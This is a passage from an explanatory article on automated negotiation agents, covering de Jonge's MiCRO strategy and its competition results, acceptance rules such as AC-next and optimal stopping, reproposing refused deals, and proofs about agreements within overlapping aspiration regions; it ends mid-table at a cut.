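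Matching B's concessions with ones of equal size is difficult because A sees B's offers but not B's utilities, so it can only measure what a change is worth to A. Suppose B moves down its own list from f to h and then to d, losing 10 utility at each step. A's utility falls from 60 to 40 at the first step, then rises to 75 at the second. An agent that plays tit-for-tat on its own utilities would punish B for the first concession and reward the second as if it were more than three times its actual size.

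Even an agent that knew B's utilities would have to decide what counts as equal, since the two agents' utilities have no common unit. It could rescale both sets of utilities to run from 0 to 1, but this is a convention and doesn't guarantee a fair exchange.

### One new offer for each new offer

De Jonge's MiCRO strategy ("Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers") avoids the measurement by counting offers. The agent sorts all deals from best to worst, as under the top-down rule. It then counts the different deals it has proposed (m) and received (n).

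1. If m ≤ n, the agent proposes the next deal on its list.
2. If m > n, it repeats one of its own earlier offers, chosen at random.
3. If the next deal on the list is worth less than its reservation value, it also repeats an earlier offer.

An agent accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it would propose at that moment. Repeating an earlier offer can be useful because the other agent can accept only the most recent offer under this protocol, and it may have become less choosy since it last saw the deal.

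MiCRO requires only a ranking of offers, not utilities. A MiCRO agent treats any new offer from the opponent as a concession, even if it looks worse than the last one, and always responds with the smallest possible concession. When B moves from f to h, the agent correctly treats this as a concession.

When two MiCRO agents negotiate over the ten deals and A opens, A proposes a, b, c, d and e in turn, and B answers with j, i, g, f and h. A turns down f when B offers it, because A still has e to propose. A then proposes f after B offers h. B accepts, because f is worth 80 to it and its next proposal, d, is worth only 60. If B opens, the roles reverse and they settle on d. Unlike in the case with fixed cutoffs, opening is a disadvantage here, because the opener is the first to come down to its sixth-best deal.

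Against an opponent that proposes only j, a MiCRO agent A proposes a and b and then stops conceding. The two reach no agreement, but A gives the opponent no reason to be stubborn.

### How MiCRO did against the champions

De Jonge tested MiCRO against the top agents from four editions of ANAC. Most of these used opponent modelling, meaning they tried to infer the other side's preferences or plans from its offers. Each pair of agents met at least three times in every domain, in both roles, with a deadline of 180 seconds. The scores are average utilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

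| Opponents | Domains | MiCRO | Best rival | MiCRO, without games against itself | Best rival, without games against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 | 0.689 | AgentLG, 0.66 | 0.663 | AgentLG, 0.66 |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 | 0.68 | MetaAgent, 0.65 | 0.66 | MetaAgent, 0.64 |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 | 0.667 | Beta One, 0.654 | 0.641 | Beta One, 0.636 |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 | 0.75 | Agent GG, 0.75 | 0.75 | Agent GG, 0.75 |

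MiCRO also beat the two Boulware agents that come with the Genius platform.

De Jonge's claim that MiCRO "clearly outperforms" the top agents is a bit strong. It ties with Agent GG, and with AgentLG when self-play is excluded. Much of its lead elsewhere comes from how well two MiCRO agents do when they negotiate with each other. The agents from 2018 and 2019 were also designed for somewhat different negotiations, with more than two parties or with incomplete knowledge of their own preferences. But his argument doesn't depend on a large margin. If an agent that doesn't learn does as well as the champions, these tests give little evidence that the champions' learning is useful.

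De Jonge's second argument comes from game theory. A tournament average gives weak and strong opponents the same weight, although few people would keep using a strategy known to be weak. He therefore also asked which agent a designer should choose, given the opponent's choice. In the test with the 2018 agents, the scores against a MiCRO opponent were 0.745 for MiCRO, 0.686 for Beta One, 0.56 for AgreeableAgent2018 and 0.54 for Meng Wan. MiCRO was the best reply to itself, so two MiCRO agents formed a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by switching alone. The same was true in the other three tests. Two Beta Ones also formed an equilibrium, but each scored only 0.708.

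Although MiCRO agents concede in small steps, two of them always reached agreement within 80 seconds in the Energy domain, which has 390,625 possible deals. They save time because they have no model of the opponent to update.

### Why it works, and where it wouldn't

To explain the results, de Jonge looked at how far MiCRO can be made to concede. Suppose both agents go down their lists at the same speed until their best k deals first overlap. An agent's balance value is the lowest utility it gets from any of the shared deals. In the ten-deal domain, k = 6, the shared deals are d and f, and both balance values are 60.

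He then showed that MiCRO never agrees to less than its balance value if the opponent is consistent. A consistent agent doesn't refuse a deal that is at least as good for it as something it has already proposed. It also doesn't turn down an offer and then propose or accept something no better, unless it has first tried to get the original offer back. For example, a seller who refuses $75 and then immediately asks for $50 is inconsistent.

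The ten deals show why the result holds. A proposes its sixth deal, f, only after B has made at least five different offers. Only three deals are worth more to B than f, so B must already have proposed f or something worse for B. A consistent B then has to accept f, so A never proposes g.

He also shows that if the balance values are above the reservation values, then in at least one of the two roles some opponent can force MiCRO down to its balance value. The balance value therefore works like a minimum, although nobody has to choose it.

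How good this minimum is depends on the domain. De Jonge compared the balance values with the Nash solution in the 35 domains of ANAC 2012 and 2013. In 29 of them, the two differed by at most 0.1 for either agent, and in 20 by at most 0.05. MiCRO therefore tends to stop near the Nash solution without any information about the other agent.

He saw no obvious reason for this, but he found a condition under which the match is perfect. If a Pareto-optimal deal has the same rank on both agents' lists, its utilities are the balance values. For example, if the deal is sixth on both lists and there are no ties, no deal can be in the top five of both, because both agents would prefer it to the Pareto-optimal one. The top parts of the two lists therefore first share a deal at rank six. The Nash solution f in the ten-deal domain doesn't meet this condition, because it is sixth on A's list but fourth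 on B's. B's balance value is 60, although f is worth 80 to B.

Adding the ten deals from the previous section, worth 95 to A and 0 to B, destroys the symmetry. A's list now starts with a and the ten new deals, followed by b. If both agents use MiCRO, B concedes from j down to c, its last deal above the reservation value, and then has nothing new to propose. By then A has offered only a and nine of the new deals, all useless to B. A won't concede further until it receives a new offer, so both end up with 25, although d and f are still available. An agent that had noticed B's lack of interest in the new deals could have skipped them.

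De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to negotiation, but he argues that the standard domains, with their weighted-sum utilities, are too easy to show whether a model is any good. He says researchers should test new agents in harder domains, such as the non-linear ones of ANAC 2014 or the board game Diplomacy, or at least compare them with MiCRO. He meant MiCRO as a benchmark, not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

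The 2022 paper gave the main results without proofs. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that de Jonge has since proved that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that typically hold in ANAC. The theorem therefore does not cover lopsided domains, like the one with ten extra deals, or opponents that change their minds about what they have refused.

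### Later competitions and three-way negotiations

MiCRO finished ninth out of 19 in the 2022 competition, but Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that a later analysis found it to form the best equilibrium among all the entrants. Both results are consistent with de Jonge's statement in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, the short note that accompanied his entry, that MiCRO can hardly be exploited but can't exploit weaker opponents either. A ranking by average score rewards agents for exploiting weaker opponents. In 2023 MiCRO came second out of 15.

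Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues then extended the strategy to negotiations with more than two agents, where it isn't obvious whose offers to count. If a MiCRO agent matched the opponent that had made the most new offers, two such agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third waited for a better deal, so each agent instead matches the opponent that has made the fewest. But then one agent might keep accepting an old offer that another kept rejecting, and the negotiation would get stuck because nobody proposed anything new. They solved this by counting accepting a deal for the first time as a concession, just like proposing it.

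The tests of this version used ten scenarios from ANAC 2015, with three agents in each negotiation. The opponents were the ANAC winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. Utilities are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent | Average utility | Average utility when there was an agreement | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.40 | 87.53 | 92.62% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.46 | 81.70 | 98.33% |
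| PonPoko | 79.59 | 88.07 | 89.64% |
| Atlas3 | 75.84 | 76.51 | 99.00% |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough that it may be due to chance, as Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues acknowledge. The other columns show that MiCRO failed to reach agreement about four times as often but made up for it with better deals.

Three MiCRO agents averaged 0.837 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of them could have gained by switching to another strategy. Three PonPokos were also in equilibrium, at 0.746. But MiCRO was the best choice against only four of the ten possible pairs of opponents. Against one MiCRO agent and one PonPoko, it scored 0.631, the lowest of the four strategies, while AgreeableAgent2018 scored 0.701, probably because those two opponents were already tough enough that a third tough agent did more harm than good. This makes it hard to agree with the paper's suggestion that MiCRO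 may be "strategically dominant", since a dominant strategy would have to be the best choice against every pair.

The rivals in this test were at least seven years old, and the scenarios came from the family of weighted-sum domains that de Jonge had called too easy. MiCRO also needs a complete ranking of the deals before it starts, which an agent may not have when it negotiates with several opponents in turn, as in the 2025 competition.

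## When to accept an offer

An agent that receives an offer can end the negotiation by accepting it. If it accepts too early, it may miss a better deal, but if it waits too long, it may get no deal. Suppose agent B offers f, worth 60 to agent A, while A hopes for d, worth 75. If A refuses and the negotiation fails, A gets 25. Refusing is better on average only if A has more than a 70% chance of getting d, because 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 25 = 60. Agent A can rarely estimate that chance well.

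A pickier agent gets better agreements but fewer of them. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) calls this the acceptance dilemma and expresses it as a product. If failure is worth zero, an agent's average utility is the share of its negotiations that end in agreement multiplied by the average utility of those agreements.

### Common acceptance rules

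In the table, x is the offer an agent has just received, U(x) is its utility to that agent, and t is the time, from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. "AC" stands for acceptance condition.

| Rule | The agent accepts x if |
|---|---|
| Constant | U(x) is at least a fixed number |
| AC-next | U(x) is at least the utility of the offer the agent would make next |
| AC-prev | U(x) is at least the utility of the agent's own last offer |
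| Aspiration | U(x) is at least the agent's current aspiration value, α(t) |
| Worst proposed | U(x) is at least the utility of the worst deal the agent has proposed so far |
| Time | t is at least T, whatever x is worth |
| Combined | AC-next allows it, or t is at least T and x compares well with the opponent's earlier offers |

AC-next was the most common rule in Baarslag and colleagues' survey of existing agents. Some designers loosen it by multiplying U(x) by a number slightly above 1 or adding a small margin. With a factor of 1.02 and a margin of 0.04, an agent that is about to propose a deal worth 0.75 to itself accepts anything worth about 0.70 or more. Designers also combine rules. For example, IAMhaggler, an entrant in the 2010 competition, accepted any offer worth at least 0.88 or within about 2% of the agent's own next or last offer.

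The combined rule requires an estimate of what the opponent will still offer, which Baarslag and colleagues base on the offers received most recently. If 2% of the time is left, the agent looks at the offers it received during the previous 2%, which is 3.6 seconds in a three-minute negotiation. It accepts the current offer if none of those was better. In a looser version, the current offer only has to be at least as good as their average.

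All these rules need the reservation value as a floor, but language models sometimes ignore that floor when they negotiate. The time rule is the most dangerous without it, because if B offered j just before the deadline, A would accept 10 when refusing would give it 25.

The same offers can lead to different deals if the agents use different acceptance rules. In the previous section, two top-down agents with cutoffs of 60 and 55 agreed on d when A opened, since B accepted any deal in its region. Under AC-next, B would refuse d, worth 60 to it, because its own next offer would be f, worth 80. A would accept f, leaving B 20 better off. But if the deadline had fallen right after A proposed d, refusing it would have left B with 25.

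### Refusing more than one has asked for

AC-next works well for an agent whose offers only get worse for itself. But many agents can pick any deal in their region, either at random or because it looks good for the opponent, so their offers can go up as well as down in value.

Suppose such an agent has proposed a deal worth 0.70 to itself, and the opponent replies with one worth 0.71. The agent plans to propose a deal worth 0.72 next, so under AC-next it refuses, even though it would have been bound to the 0.70 deal if the opponent had accepted. If time then runs out, the agent has lost a deal better than one it had proposed itself.

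The aspiration rule fixes this. An agent that proposed a deal worth 0.70 had an aspiration value of at most 0.70 at the time. If that value never rises, it is still at most 0.70, so the agent accepts 0.71 whatever it planned to propose next. Under the worst-proposed rule, the agent also accepts 0.71, and it only needs to remember its own offers.

AC-prev also works here if the agent's last offer was the deal worth 0.70, but not if it has since proposed one worth 0.73. Baarslag and colleagues write that, in general, AC-next is never worse than AC-prev. That is true of agents whose offers steadily fall in value, but in this example AC-prev accepts a deal that AC-next would reject.

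An agent that refuses 0.71 after proposing 0.70 is also inconsistent in de Jonge's sense, so his guarantee for MiCRO doesn't cover negotiations with such an agent. MiCRO never does this, because it compares offers with the worst deal it would propose.

The aspiration and worst-proposed rules differ when an agent hasn't yet offered its least attractive acceptable deals. If A has an aspiration value of 60 and has proposed only a and b, it accepts e, worth 65, under the aspiration rule. It refuses e under the worst-proposed rule because b, the worse of its two proposals, is worth 90. An agent using the aspiration rule accepts the first satisfactory offer, so if its aspiration value is low and fixed, it can settle for much less than the opponent would have given. Starting with a high aspiration value and then lowering it reduces this problem.

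### Swapping the rules of the 2010 competitors

In the 2010 competition, the three highest-ranked agents considered both time and utility when deciding whether to accept. The next three considered only utility. Agent Smith also considered both time and utility but came last, because its acceptance rule contained a programming mistake. The ranking alone couldn't show how much the acceptance rules mattered, since the agents also made different offers.

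To separate the two, Baarslag and colleagues removed the acceptance rules from three leading entrants, Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler, and kept the parts that chose offers. They tested these parts with 102 acceptance rules in turn, counting different settings of the same rule separately. The opponents were all seven entrants from 2010, also without their acceptance rules, so they could make offers but never accept one.

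The agents negotiated in four scenarios. In the smallest, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a laptop, with 27 possible deals. The others were a sale of bicycle parts (180 deals), a tobacco-control agreement between England and Zimbabwe (576) and a shared grocery list (1,600). The researchers left out larger domains because some of the agents couldn't handle them. Each negotiation lasted at most three minutes, failing to agree was worth zero, and deals didn't lose value over time. Counting both roles in every scenario and 15 repetitions, each rule was tested in 2,520 negotiations.

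| Rule | Average utility | Negotiations that ended in agreement | Average utility of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.90 | 0.343 | 36% | 0.952 |
| Constant, 0.80 | 0.501 | 60% | 0.842 |
| Constant, 0.55 | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| Constant, 0.20 | 0.492 | 100% | 0.492 |
| Time, last 5% | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| AC-prev | 0.680 | 80% | 0.851 |
| AC-next | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| AC-next, factor 1.02 and margin 0.04 | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
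| Combined, last 1%, best offer so far | 0.737 | 93% | 0.796 |
| Combined, last 1%, average recent offer | 0.759 | 98% | 0.774 |
| Combined, last 2%, best recent offer | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

The constant thresholds show the dilemma most clearly. An agent that held out for 0.90 got excellent deals but failed in almost two thirds of its negotiations. One that accepted anything above 0.20 always reached agreement, usually on a poor deal. The best threshold overall was 0.55, but the best was around 0.6 for the bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 for the groceries, while any value up to 0.8 did equally well for the laptop. A designer who doesn't know the domain in advance can therefore easily choose a bad threshold.

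AC-next did better because its standard moves with the agent's own offers. But it depends entirely on those offers to bring the two sides together, so if neither side concedes enough before the deadline, the agent rejects every offer. That happened in 19% of the negotiations. The combined rule nearly eliminated these failures, though the deals it reached were modestly worse.

Baarslag and colleagues report that the combined rule beat the plain version of AC-next by about 12%. Its lead over the loosened version in the table is only about 3%, but that is still well outside the variation between repetitions. The lead also doesn't depend on one setting, since the version that used the best recent offer scored 0.756, 0.762 and 0.761 when it relaxed in the last 3%, 2% and 1% of the time. The agents' original rules scored 0.737. That doesn't match their published agreement rate of 89% and average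 of 0.774 per agreement, which would give only 0.69, but the combined rule is ahead on either figure.

The set-up probably exaggerates the benefit of accepting near the deadline. Because the opponents couldn't accept offers, every refusal at the end led to failure, while in an ordinary negotiation the opponent might have accepted the agent's last offer. The lack of a time discount also favoured patience. Under the time rule, for example, agents did better the later they accepted, which might not hold if deals lost value over time.

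### How good should an offer be when ten more are coming?

Some rules compare an offer with a simple standard. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) also describes "optimal strategies", which rely on a forecast of the opponent's offers. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) derives such a strategy using optimal stopping, the mathematics of deciding when to stop waiting for something better.

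Let vⱼ be the average utility an agent can expect if it refuses the current offer with j offers still to come. It should accept an offer worth at least vⱼ. With no more offers to come, refusing leads to failure, so v₀ = 0 in their model. The other values follow from

vⱼ = E[max(X, vⱼ₋₁)]

where X is the unknown utility of the next offer and E stands for the average over everything it might be. When the next offer arrives, the agent can take it or go on, and it will choose whichever is worth more.

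Suppose each offer is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1. With one offer to come, refusing is worth 0.5 on average. With two to come, the agent will accept the next one if it is worth more than 0.5. This happens half the time, and such offers average 0.75. Otherwise the agent waits for the last offer, which averages 0.5. The value of refusing is therefore ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.625. With j offers to come, the value of refusing is vⱼ = ½ + ½(vⱼ₋₁)².

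| Offers still to come | Cutoff if all utilities are equally likely | Cutoff if all England–Zimbabwe deals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.645 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.734 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.795 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.934 |

England–Zimbabwe has few very bad deals and few very good ones. Compared with other domains, an agent can therefore be choosier when only one or two offers remain, but it should settle for less when many remain.

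These cutoffs amount to an aspiration value that falls over time. The opponent here proposes deals at random and never reacts, so the agent should lower its standard only because it has fewer chances left. The value stays high for most of the negotiation and drops steeply at the end, much like the Boulware curve.

In a long negotiation of this kind, a fixed cutoff does almost as well as the optimal rule. With 100 random offers, the best fixed cutoff is 0.948, which yields 0.969 on average, compared with 0.981 for the optimal rule. With two offers, the best fixed cutoff is ⅓, which yields 0.593 instead of 0.625. So calculating the optimal rule matters most when few offers remain.

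Real opponents' offers can look random to the agent receiving them, even though they aren't chosen at random. An opponent may concede steadily by its own valuation while the value of its offers to the agent jumps up and down. In the 2011 competition, only 25% of moves were better for the other side than the previous offer.

How well the rule works depends on how accurately the agent predicts the other's offers. Suppose A believes that B's next offer, the last one, is equally likely to be any of the ten deals. A then expects 61 from refusing the current offer, counting j as 25, the value of leaving, because A would leave rather than accept it. A therefore turns down f, which is worth 60. But if B chooses only from the seven deals in its own region, d to j, refusing is worth about 49, so A loses about 11 points on average by turning down f.

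Baarslag and Hindriks first tested their rule against an opponent that made random offers. When the two sides were dividing a pie, the rule obtained 86% of it on average with 10 rounds and 98% with 100, exactly as the theory predicts. It beat all the agents from the 2010 and 2011 competitions, some by a wide margin, but the test favored the rule because the opponent behaved exactly as the theory assumes.

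They then tested the agent in six scenarios against opponents that conceded over time. The agent had to forecast their offers, using Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that extrapolates from past data and estimates the uncertainty. The forecasts were too optimistic because they used only the best offer from each stretch of time, so an agent that relied on them held out for too much. A cruder version, which assumed that every utility between zero and an optimistic maximum was equally likely, scored slightly higher than the competition agents. A plain Boulware agent also did surprisingly well.

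The opponents in these tests ignored the agent's offers and couldn't accept them. An opponent that reacts may become tougher or more generous depending on the offers it receives, so the agent's own behavior could then change the probabilities it relies on. "Optimal" here means only the best reply to a known pattern of offers.

### Rules that agents learn by practice

Later researchers tried to avoid explicit forecasts by letting agents learn from many negotiations. They mostly used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn more reward. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats acceptance as a stopping problem, in which the agent must choose when to end the negotiation. If deals keep their value and the opponent keeps conceding, the best time to accept is the last possible moment, but an agent that waits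 any longer gets nothing. In the paper's experiments, the trained agent stopped earlier against opponents that conceded faster.

Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2022), in *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation*, divided the negotiation into phases and let the network choose between familiar acceptance rules in each. The agent could compare an offer with its own next offer, a fixed cutoff, a cutoff set by the network, or a quantile (which could change with time) of the offers received so far. A designer can see which rules the agent has chosen, which is much harder with a network that only outputs "accept" or "reject". They report that their agent outperformed existing ones in both its own utility and the two sides' joint results.

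What such an agent learns depends on how its designers define success. Bagga and colleagues rewarded their acceptance component for an agreement only if the deal was worth at least as much to their agent as to the opponent. They rewarded a refusal if the offer was worth at least as much to the opponent. In the ten-deal domain, with utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, f is worth 0.60 to A and 0.80 to B, so accepting it would bring A a penalty of 1 and refusing it would bring a reward of 0.60. This pushes A to refuse f, the Nash solution, and it relies on comparing utilities that have no common unit. The training environment also requires the opponent's true utilities, although the agent doesn't see them.

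Older acceptance rules are still used, even alongside learned strategies. Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai (2021), in *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies*, trained networks to choose what to offer but kept the combined rule of Baarslag and colleagues for deciding when to accept. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025), which covers negotiations over cloud computing contracts, still describes agents that accept any offer better than their own counteroffer, and agents whose cutoffs fall towards a deadline.

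### Proposing a refused deal back

An agent that refuses an offer can sometimes still get the same deal by proposing it later, which is called reproposing. Suppose both top-down agents use AC-next and A opens. When B offers f, A refuses because it has yet to propose e, which it prefers. B turns e down and offers h, which is worth only 40 to A. A then proposes f, and B accepts. Refusing f at first let A try for a better deal and only delayed the agreement.

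Reproposing the opponent's past offers is especially useful for an agent whose aspiration value is falling. A deal that was too poor when the opponent offered it may later enter the agent's region. If the opponent's minimum hasn't risen, the deal then lies in both agents' regions, and the agent knows this without modeling the opponent's preferences. Such past offers are usually the safest deals the agent could propose at that point.

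If opponents always accepted their own earlier offers when an agent reproposed them, agents would have less reason to accept early. With ten random offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, an agent that waited for all ten and then reproposed the best would get 0.909 on average, compared with 0.861 for the optimal rule without reproposing. Neither of the 2013 experiments allowed for this, because their opponents couldn't accept anything. The restriction hurt the combined rule that waited for an offer as good as the best so far the most, because its agents could otherwise have reproposed that best offer.

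To repropose an earlier deal, the agent needs enough time for one more offer and a reply. Reproposing also shows the opponent that the agent would now settle for that deal, and an opponent that isn't consistent may respond by asking for more. An agent that is running out of time may do better to accept a slightly worse offer that is still open.

The cloud survey describes a protocol whose rules include a similar step. Some offers are tentative, and the recipient can't accept them immediately. If a tentative offer is good enough, the recipient sends the same deal back as an offer that the other side can accept.

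An agent can also repeat its own offers, as MiCRO does. This makes particular sense against an opponent that accepts partly by chance. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating language models, uses scripted counterparts that never accept a price beyond their limit and accept a price within it only with a certain probability, which depends partly on deadline pressure. A single refusal therefore doesn't prove that a price is beyond the counterpart's limit. Repeating the offer may get it accepted, although some of the counterparts become less willing to accept if the other side concedes quickly.

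## Why agreements fall where the two regions overlap

Two agents that keep to their aspiration regions can agree only on a deal that lies in both. Chakraborty and colleagues write that "an agreement always stays in an intersection of aspiration regions", and their reason is that both agents make offers from the upper part of their own utility range. That is only half of the argument, since one agent also has to accept. In full, it has three premises:

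1. Each agent proposes only deals in its own region.
2. Each agent accepts only deals in its own region.
3. Neither region changes between an offer and its acceptance.

An agreement is a deal that one agent proposed and the other accepted. The deal was in the proposer's region when the proposer offered it, and in the other agent's region when that agent accepted it. Neither region changed in between, so both contain the deal at the moment of agreement.

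No agreement can fall outside the overlap. Whether the agents find a deal inside it, and how good that deal is, depends on how they choose their offers.

### When an agent doesn't keep to its region

Suppose A has an aspiration value of 60 and B has one of 55, so their regions overlap at d, e and f. A proposes g, which is worth only 45 to A, perhaps to look generous. Offers are binding under the protocol, so if B accepts, A must take a deal outside its own region.

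An agent can make offers in no particular order and still keep them all within its region. The agents described in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, for example, draw a random value for each issue and redraw until they have a deal they find acceptable.

An agent may also accept a deal outside its region, most likely just before a deadline. If A's last offer is b, B may take it because 35 is better than the 25 it would get without an agreement. The agreement is then in A's region but not in B's.

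Replying that B's aspiration value must have dropped to 35 at that moment would save the claim only by making it untestable. If we infer an agent's region from what it accepts, every agreement lies in the overlap by definition. To test the claim, we have to know the aspiration values independently, as we can with software.

Finally, the proposer's region can shrink before the other agent replies. Suppose A proposes f, then hears of an alternative worth 70 and raises its aspiration value to 70 before B replies. If B accepts, A has to honour a deal it would no longer propose. Lowering the aspiration value can't cause this problem, because it only enlarges the region. The premise that neither region changes is therefore stricter than necessary, since the argument works as long as the proposer's region still contains the offered deal when the other agent accepts.

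### Three results for top-down agents

We can say much more if both agents propose the deals in their regions from best to worst. Assume also that each agent has a fixed aspiration value, that no two deals are worth the same to it, and that it accepts any offer in its region and doesn't walk away while it still has deals to propose.

Given enough rounds, such agents reach an agreement if and only if their regions overlap. If the regions do not overlap, no deal is acceptable to both agents. If they do, each agent's list contains at least one deal from the overlap, so one of them eventually offers such a deal, and the other accepts it.

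We can also calculate when this happens. Let k be the position of the opener's favourite overlap deal on the opener's list, and let m be the position of the other agent's favourite overlap deal on its own list. The successful offer comes in round

min(2k − 1, 2m)

The opener makes offers in odd rounds, so it proposes its k-th deal in round 2k − 1. The other agent makes offers in even rounds, so it proposes its m-th deal in round 2m. If these are the first deals each agent proposes inside the overlap, the successful offer comes in the earlier of the two rounds, because the receiving agent refuses every offer outside the overlap. The acceptance takes one more turn.

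The agreement is also Pareto-optimal. Suppose one agent proposed x and the other accepted it, although both preferred another deal, y. The proposer ranks y above x, so it must have proposed y earlier. The other agent also prefers y to x, and x is in its region, so y is too. It would therefore have accepted y, and the negotiation would have ended before the proposer offered x. No two deals are worth the same to either agent, so no other deal can be better for one agent and equally good for the other.

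None of these proofs uses the size of the utilities. The agents need only a ranking and a cutoff somewhere in it.

The assumption about ties matters, though. Suppose we add a deal worth 75 to A, the same as d, and 65 to B, 5 more than d. A might propose d first, and B would accept it, although the new deal would have been better for B and no worse for A. With ties, the proof still shows that no other deal is better for both agents, but another deal may be better for one and equally good for the other.

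Whether the regions include their boundaries can also determine whether the agents agree. If A's aspiration value is 75 and B's is 60, the overlap contains only d, which is worth exactly 75 to A and 60 to B. If the agents accepted only offers worth more than their aspiration values, as the households do, each would propose d and the other would refuse it.

### Efficiency without knowing the opponent

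Two top-down agents reach a Pareto-optimal deal with no knowledge of each other. Tykhonov (2010), however, analysed existing strategies in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies* and concluded that knowledge of the opponent is "essential to reach near Pareto-efficient outcomes".

The agents can agree on a deal in the overlap because they have time to try every deal in order. Suppose the domain has N deals, of which s lie in the overlap. Before offering its favourite deal in the overlap, each agent offers deals that only it finds acceptable. The two agents have no such deals in common, and there are at most N − s of them in total. Because the agents take turns, an offer is accepted by round N − s + 1.

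With ten deals and an overlap of three, that is round 8. In the competition's Energy domain, which has 390,625 deals, an overlap of 1,000 deals could leave the agents waiting until round 389,626. Most deadlines come much sooner, so an agent in such a domain has to skip deals and needs some idea of which ones the opponent would like. Tykhonov's conclusion is about agents of this kind, so it doesn't conflict with the proof.

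Agents that make random offers from their regions lose the guarantee even in a small domain. With values of 60 and 55, the first deal in the overlap that either agent proposes is equally likely to be d, e or f. They settle on e one time in three, although both prefer d.

The results apply when both agents follow the rules, which they may not want to do. When A offers d, for example, B gains by refusing it and proposing f, as it did under AC-next. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences (2018)* covers agents that think ahead in this way, working out which deal the rest of the negotiation would lead to before they accept or refuse. The paper proves, by induction on the number of deals left, that the outcome is again Pareto-optimal. Like the proofs for top-down agents, this one uses only rankings, but these agents have to reason much more.

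### Who gains from moving first

The formula explains why opening was an advantage for the two top-down agents with aspiration values of 60 and 55. A's list is a, b, c, d, e, f and B's is j, i, g, f, h, d, e. A's favourite overlap deal, d, and B's, f, are each fourth on their agent's list, so k and m are both 4. Whoever opens, the successful offer comes in round min(7, 8) = 7, which is the opener's turn.

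| Round | If A opens | If B opens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proposes a | B proposes j |
| 2 | B proposes j | A proposes a |
| 3 | A proposes b | B proposes i |
| 4 | B proposes i | A proposes b |
| 5 | A proposes c | B proposes g |
| 6 | B proposes g | A proposes c |
| 7 | A proposes d, and B accepts | B proposes f, and A accepts |

Making the first offer is worth 15 to A and 20 to B. The outcome is Pareto-optimal whichever agent goes first. Deal e is also in the overlap, but these agents never agree on it because each proposes d before e.

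Opening is an advantage only when the two agents' favourite deals in the overlap happen to be equally far down their respective lists. If one agent's favourite is higher on its list, that agent proposes it before the other agent reaches its own favourite, even when the other agent opens.

Suppose we add a single deal worth 95 to A and nothing to B. A now proposes a, the new deal, b and c before d, which has moved down to fifth place. B still has f in fourth place. If B opens, it proposes f in round 7. If A opens, B proposes f in round 8, one round before A would have proposed d. A gets 60 either way. Proposing the new deal takes up one of A's turns, so A no longer has any chance of getting d.

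A top-down agent therefore does well when the deals at the top of its list are also acceptable to the other agent. The number of points it gives up with each offer makes no difference. If b and c were worth 99 and 98 to A, A would propose the same deals in the same rounds.

### How a falling aspiration value can waste a good deal

The proof of Pareto-optimality assumes that an agent would have accepted a better deal if it had received one earlier. This may not be true if the agent has since lowered its aspiration value.

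Suppose A keeps its aspiration value at 65 and B starts at 65. A's region is a to e and B's is f to j, so the regions don't overlap. A opens, and over the first eight rounds it proposes a, b, c and d, while B proposes j, i, g and f. B refuses d in round 7 because it is worth only 60 to B, and A refuses f in round 8 for the same reason. In round 9, B lowers its aspiration value to 55 just as A proposes e. B accepts, so A gets 65 and B gets 55. Deal d would have given A 75 and B 60.

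B's new region contains both d and e, but A has already offered d and is now offering e. If B had lowered its value two rounds earlier, it would have accepted d. Even in round 9, B could do better by proposing d again, which A would still accept, than by accepting e.

A smaller drop would also have helped. If B had lowered its value only to 60, it would have refused e, leaving d as the only deal in the overlap. The agents would have agreed on d as soon as A offered it again or B reached it on its own list.

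The proof can fail only if the accepting agent's value falls. If that value is fixed, the proof still works even if the proposer's value has been falling, because the proposer adds deals to the bottom of its list and continues in the same order. In the example, an agreement that B proposed and A accepted would still have been in the overlap, despite B's change of mind.

Agents whose aspiration values fall will still reach an agreement, though not necessarily an efficient one, provided that both values eventually stop falling, the regions then overlap, and the agents keep negotiating. Take any deal in the final overlap, and consider the agent whose region it entered last, or either agent if it entered both regions at once. That agent can't have proposed the deal before it entered its region, so the deal is still on its list. Unless the agents agree on something else first, that agent will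 eventually propose the deal and the other will accept it. An agent that runs out of new deals in the meantime can repeat old offers.

### Households that lend each other electricity

In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulated cooperative, each household has solar panels and a battery. When judging an energy loan, a household considers how much energy it would lose over the next 24 hours by charging and discharging its battery, and how much it would have to trade with the outside market in that time. The households weight these two criteria differently and keep their weights private.

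The paper gives a toy example with two households and five hours. A positive number means a household needs energy in that hour, and a negative number means it has a surplus.

| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
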